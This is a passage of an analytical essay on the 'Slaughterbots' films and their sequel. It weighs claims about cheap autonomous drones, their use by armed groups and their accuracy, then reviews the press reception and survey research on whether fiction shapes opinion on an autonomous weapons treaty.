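In a city of a million people, the executive's promise would require drones that cost $50 each and never fail. The computers alone in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Mass production could lower that price, and DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) estimated that the war in Ukraine had already made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper, which supports Russell's argument. But a defence that cuts the share of drones getting through from 10% to 1% cancels out a tenfold fall in price.

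Russell had allowed for heavy drone losses from the beginning. In an interview for Topol's *Attack of the Killer Robots* (2016), a BuzzFeed article excerpted in TYWKIWDBI's *Autonomous weapons are not just science fiction* (2017), he imagined ten million weapons attacking New York and said that only 5 or 10% would have to find a target. That would mean 500,000 to a million deaths. Ten million drones would cost $500 million at $50 each or $5 billion at $500 each, so a large state could afford them but a gang could not.

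The share that would get through is harder to estimate than the price. Jamming is one of Scharre's countermeasures, but jamming control links doesn't work against drones that have none, like those in Zaporizhzhia. Physical barriers still work, as the wall there showed, but nobody can put a whole city behind wire. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, pointed out on Lawfare that governments can't spread secret military equipment over cities or put it in the back of police cars. He called the defence of cities a hard research problem that needed early funding. Some of this work has only recently begun. Germany was planning counter-drone units for nine cities in September 2026, according to DroneXL (2026).

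On present evidence, Scharre is right about small groups. At $500 each, 50,000 drones would cost $25 million, and half of them would have to get through to kill 25,000 people. Few terrorists have that much money or could launch that many drones at once. Russell's warning is more plausible for a state that has factories and attacks an unprepared city.

### Criminals, cartels and armed groups

In TNW's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021), Tegmark explained why he thought civilians would mostly use the weapons on other civilians. He said that if a slaughterbot cost as much as an AK-47, drug cartels would prefer it because they could kill without getting caught and could reach a judge despite bodyguards. He expected that anyone who wanted somebody dead would soon be able to do the same.

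Armed groups use drones. The jihadist group ISIS turned small ones into flying bombs, and somebody tried to assassinate the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones, according to Breaking Defense. In early 2018 Scharre counted thirteen homemade drones in an attack on a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats in an attack on a Saudi-flagged tanker. By 2021 Mexican cartels and the Houthi movement in Yemen were using armed drones extensively, and armed groups in Colombia have since attacked soldiers and police with them.

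As far as is publicly known, people either steered these weapons or entered the coordinates beforehand. The cartels and ISIS have mostly used remotely piloted commercial drones, while the Houthis also have long-range models that fly to a programmed location. Tegmark was right that small, cheap flying weapons would spread, but the groups that have them have not needed autonomy.

The war in Ukraine suggests why. Armies there want autonomous drones because jamming breaks the link between pilot and aircraft, and because the enemy hunts the pilots. A cartel attacking a rival or a village usually has neither problem. This could change as police forces buy jammers, which would give criminals one of the same reasons to want autonomous drones.

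There is some evidence that small teams are trying to develop the software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its AI model, Claude, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists six weapons cases from that report, including one in which freelancers in Russia were working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. According to DroneXL, their software could pick targets, including people, without a human veto. The freelancers were not necessarily criminals like those in the film, and they may well have hoped to sell to the Russian army.

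Tegmark's argument that killers would escape punishment is also only partly convincing. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible. But in Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal from the unencrypted computer in the wreckage. A careful attacker would leave less evidence, though the weapon itself can still provide some.

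### Are the weapons in the films too accurate?

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher associated with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, welcomed the attention that the sequel would bring. But he told Hambling for *‘If Human, Kill’* that both films show precise weapons, whereas real ones were still crude and unreliable. A drone that spares children and unarmed people might seem better than the piloted strikes of recent wars, so the film could lead viewers to want the weapons it was meant to warn against. Holland Michel thought that real autonomous weapons might never be reliable enough to use lawfully, even under existing rules.

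Little public evidence exists on how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target. Kallenborn told The Verge in 2021 that image recognition was "highly brittle" and mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel led the software to a completely different conclusion. He called it an open question how often such errors happen in real use. The best-known wartime figure is for software that suggests targets. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had accepted an error rate of about 10% from Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how often a drone would misidentify what its camera sees.

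The reports from Ukraine fit Holland Michel's description better than the film's. The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get past a wall, and other Russian drones of the same kind did not explode. The drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar were set to destroy anything in a given area, so they did not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Russell thinks both sides of the debate pay too much attention to accuracy. People who claim that autonomous weapons will protect civilians assume that armies will use them just as they use piloted drones. If they are cheap and need no pilots, armies may use them far more often, and other people may use them too. Suppose that an autonomous drone kills a civilian in 5% of attacks and a piloted one in 10%. If an army switches to autonomous drones and attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half, even though the new weapon is twice as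 accurate. Accuracy can also make a weapon more dangerous, for example if someone programs a swarm to kill only members of one ethnic group.

This is a good answer to the claim that precise weapons would be humane. Holland Michel's concern about the films remains, because their viewers see the precision and may not think about the numbers. But his suggestion that unreliability might keep the weapons out of use now looks too hopeful. Russell had warned that a weapon working 80% of the time is good enough for an army. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia tested its drones over a city while they were still missing their targets.

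## How was it received, and is fiction a sound way to argue for arms control?

Journalists who covered *if human: kill()* in December 2021 mostly accepted its warning and repeated FLI's case for a treaty. No published study seems to have tested whether the film changed anyone's mind, and research on other fiction gives little reason to expect a large effect on public opinion. Fiction can show people what an autonomous weapon would do, which Russell had struggled to get across in other ways, but it cannot show how likely the attacks are or whether a treaty would prevent them.

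### The press and the audience

Axios called the film "horrific", referring to its scenes rather than the film-making. The rest of its short article described the danger as FLI sees it and quoted only Tegmark. TNW, which also quoted only Tegmark, called the images "nightmarish" and adopted FLI's demand in its headline, which ended "and we need a ban". It did warn readers that activists did not expect to get one that week.

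Kyle Mizokami's headline in Popular Mechanics included "Why the United Nations Must Ban 'Slaughterbots'", as if the need for a ban were settled. Will Knight's headline in Wired, "Autonomous Weapons Are Here, but the World Isn't Ready for Them", was about the weapons, not the film, and presented as fact what the evidence from Libya had left open.

David Hambling's Forbes article, *‘If Human, Kill’*, was more independent. He thought legal controls "can only help", but pointed out that much of the technology is already public or belongs to large companies. He also quoted an outside expert, Arthur Holland Michel, who objected that the weapons in both films are too accurate. Hambling ended by quoting Elon Musk, who replied only "Yikes" to the video on Twitter.

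DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms* remarked that "even" Musk seemed alarmed. But Musk was hardly neutral, since in 2015 he had signed the open letter against autonomous weapons and given FLI $10 million.

The sequel had passed two million views on YouTube by 8 December, eight days after its release, and DroneDJ reported more than three million. The Future of Life Institute itself gives the highest figure, claiming that over 10 million people have watched the film on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms, about a seventh of what it claims for the first film. Platforms count views, so the number of people is probably lower.

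### Why views do not measure persuasion

A view means only that somebody started the video. They may have stopped after ten seconds or already agreed with FLI. Some viewers also have more influence over a treaty than others. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few officials in Moscow or Washington can outweigh ten million people on YouTube.

The closest parallel that has been studied is *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Over 80 million Americans watched it, and many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports on telephone surveys of random national samples, carried out that evening before and after the broadcast. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments, and no new antinuclear movement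 followed. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, apparently because people rallied round their leader.

Another survey did find effects, though not on opinions about policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war and thought they were less likely to survive one. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched it, which the researchers attributed to the publicity. The *Slaughterbots* sequel, however, did not become a national controversy as *The Day After* had.

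A film may also reach one powerful viewer. Webb (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that Reagan watched the drama *The Day After* and "was moved". Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him greatly depressed, but also that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Supporters and opponents of new missiles could both have agreed with that. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but this was four years after the film and under a new Soviet leader, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

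### Does fear take the place of argument?

Scharre wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the 2017 film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, and that its slick production helped hide its leaps of logic. Matt McFarland of CNN thought the debate had taken a "sensationalistic" turn, from researchers' open letters about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 to their warnings of "slaughterbots" two years later. Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, feared that overactive imagination would lead to panic and distress.

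Most of this also applies to the sequel. The second film does offer a remedy, the ICRC's treaty, but doesn't argue for it. Its developers and generals state the opposing case in slogans, and then the massacres prove them wrong. Since the writers decide what happens, they never have to answer Scharre's point that defences might work.

Campaigners can reply that they had made the argument elsewhere. Before turning to film, Russell had given dozens of presentations, taken part in hundreds of media interviews and events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. In 2018 he and three colleagues answered Scharre in detail. A film of a few minutes could hardly include that much detail, but it could prompt people to look for the longer discussion.

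That defence is stronger when the longer discussion includes opponents. ABC followed *The Day After* with a live debate whose guests included the astronomer Carl Sagan and Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz. FLI's panel on the sequel had only supporters of binding rules.

Stop Killer Robots tried a documentary instead. Its 23-minute *Immoral Code* argues that people decide whether to use force by drawing on values and upbringing that a machine does not have (Human Rights Watch, 2022). A viewer can dispute this claim more easily than a story, but Russell expected arguments of this kind to fail with governments because they distrust each other's morality.

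The accusation of scaremongering is older than either film. In 2013 Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" and that the killer robots meme was central to its campaign. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that this accusation makes sense only if the words frighten people. She tested whether they do in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens and reported the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some respondents read questions in dry military language, while others read about "lethal robots" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% of Americans were strongly opposed to the weapons, and Carpenter concluded that the campaign was channelling an existing fear.

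Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied fiction itself, in an experiment that *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2018. They explain on the political science site Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

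Neither the order nor the wording had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the keenest science fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is weak evidence that films influenced them, because people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways.

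None of these studies tested *if human: kill()*. Young and Carpenter asked about Hollywood films that people had already seen, and a realistic film made to persuade might have a greater effect. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, did find that fiction can influence political attitudes. In three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, though this is not the effect FLI wanted. Jones and Paris also note that audiences argue back less against fiction, which is close to Scharre's complaint.

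Opposition to the weapons may also be less firm than Carpenter's figures suggest. In Duck of Minerva (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rises when a survey presents autonomous weapons as more necessary. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, cautions that earlier experiments involved mostly American participants and often used scenarios with terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. But if Horowitz is right, a film about unstoppable weapons could backfire, because some viewers may conclude that their own country needs them first.

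### "Why are we discussing science fiction?"

The Russian ambassador put this question to Russell in Geneva in 2017, adding that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. That objection is easy to raise against a film with actors and computer-generated drones. The *Terminator* films had already caused the same problem. ICDS (2018), published by an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Scharre's book, where he is "continually struck" by their influence on the debate. He wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if science fiction had not prepared them to.

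But the ambassador could have said this without a film. According to Russell, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had themselves insisted that the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The ambassador's forecast was also wrong. The Kargu's Turkish maker had revealed the drone earlier the same year. Within nine years, Ukrainian investigators were examining the remains of a Russian drone that had apparently been searching for a target on its own.

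Many AI researchers believed the fictional sales pitch, which Russell sees as a sign of how far the technology had come. This was a mixed success, though, because a campaign that depends on experts' trust risks losing it if they discover they have been fooled.

Russell also noticed that newspapers were gradually replacing pictures of the Terminator with stills from the first film, which is a better answer to the criticism. Newspapers were going to illustrate the subject with something, and a small quadcopter is much closer than the Terminator to the weapons armies are now testing. If his impression is correct, the film did some good even if it changed no votes in Geneva.

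A reader of Carpenter's blog post similarly worried that the comic-book term "killer robots" would help opponents belittle the issue. Carpenter answered that her survey had found little effect in that direction either. Campaigners had told her that the label was mainly meant to interest the media, and she thought it had worked. She later interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), because scholars had often asserted a link between popular culture and policy but had rarely observed one.

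The criticism applies less to the sequel. By 2021 few governments could say that autonomous weapons were decades away, and the United States resisted a treaty by proposing a voluntary code instead. Russia's more recent objection, that rules would be "premature", resembles the ambassador's, but Russia would probably have made it without any film.

### A good story and a likely one

People tend to find an event more probable when a story explains how it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although a suspension after an invasion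 cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

The 2017 film is open to this criticism because its plot depends on several things happening together, and a viewer who has just watched the whole sequence probably won't work out their combined probability. If each of the four assumptions Scharre found in it, from mass production to capable terrorists, had an independent 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all four would be only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

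The sequel is less vulnerable because it shows separate attacks. If four kinds of attack were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. But the film's attacks are not really independent, because all the civilian ones require autonomous weapons to have become cheap, reliable and easy to buy. Without such weapons, most of the film's attacks could not happen.

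There is little direct evidence on whether fiction distorts people's estimates in this field. Schofield and Pavelchak found that *The Day After* and the controversy around it affected how likely people thought a nuclear war was. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) write in *Adopting AI* that science fiction makes the worst outcomes of autonomous weapons easier to imagine. Their surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 showed a slight rise in opposition to military AI, but they did not test whether films had affected it.

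Forecasts offer a rough check on one of the film's scenes. In 2022 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an autonomous assassination would take place by 2025. Its *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that the question resolved "no" in January 2025 but was close. The charity still uses the word "slaughterbots" and now considers such weapons a permanent part of war, so it seems to think the film was premature more than wrong.

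The usual defence of such fiction is that it is meant as a warning, not a forecast. Human Rights Watch's *Bringing Dystopian Dogs to Heel* (2025) compares autonomous weapons to the Mechanical Hound, the robot that hunts people in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It cites Bradbury's remark that he wrote science fiction to prevent the future, not to predict it. On this view, a film succeeds if it helps to prevent the attack it depicts.

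This is a fair point about Bradbury, but it is a weaker defence of FLI. Governments give something up when they join a treaty, so they first need some idea of how probable the danger is. FLI also described the sequel as showing that autonomous weapons "have arrived", and viewers are entitled to ask for evidence of a claim about the present.

### Does it draw attention away from weapons already in use?

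Armies already use software that suggests targets, and an officer may approve its suggestions with very little checking. In the sequel's attacks, the machines choose targets without human approval, so someone who learned about military AI only from the film might think that requiring that approval would solve the problem.

One criticism comes from the wider debate, not from reviews of either film. Introducing its interview with Robert Sparrow, Jacobin complains that arguments about whether AI will one day kill everybody have obscured the people it is killing now, and it mentions the system Israel used to select targets in Gaza. FLI's films are about people using weapons on other people, not an AI apocalypse, so they at least partly support Jacobin's point. Sparrow himself said he was glad people were drawing attention to autonomous weapons.

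Sparrow's examples suggest that the films give a narrow picture of autonomy. He mentions an American anti-ship missile that picks out the most valuable ship once it is fired towards an enemy fleet, and anti-tank mines that count passing vehicles so that the first mine explodes only when the column is inside the minefield. He finds it hard to worry much about the mines. Neither weapon looks like a slaughterbot, and the ban on targeting people would not cover them.

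In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write that public and academic debate has concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, although these are "only an edge case" among the military uses of AI. For their study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in six European countries, the United States, China and Taiwan in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, the AI advised a person in one use, acted with a person involved in another, and acted alone in the third.

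In all nine countries, people gave the least support to AI that kills without human control. Much of the public therefore already agrees with FLI's central demand, and did so before the sequel. An earlier poll that Russell cites found that 61% of adults in 28 countries favoured a ban, so public support for these weapons was never the film's main obstacle.

People who thought it wrong in principle for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but this belief had only a limited connection with their views of military AI in general. Those views depended most on whether they thought AI was beneficial, and next on how hawkish they were on foreign policy. So even a film that hardened opposition to slaughterbots might not increase opposition to targeting software. This limits what FLI could achieve with this subject, but it doesn't show that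 the film took attention from anything else.

The survey also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, a more awkward result for campaigners who rely on alarm. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. The survey cannot show why, but the researchers suggest that some people who consider AI dangerous may see having it as a strategic necessity.
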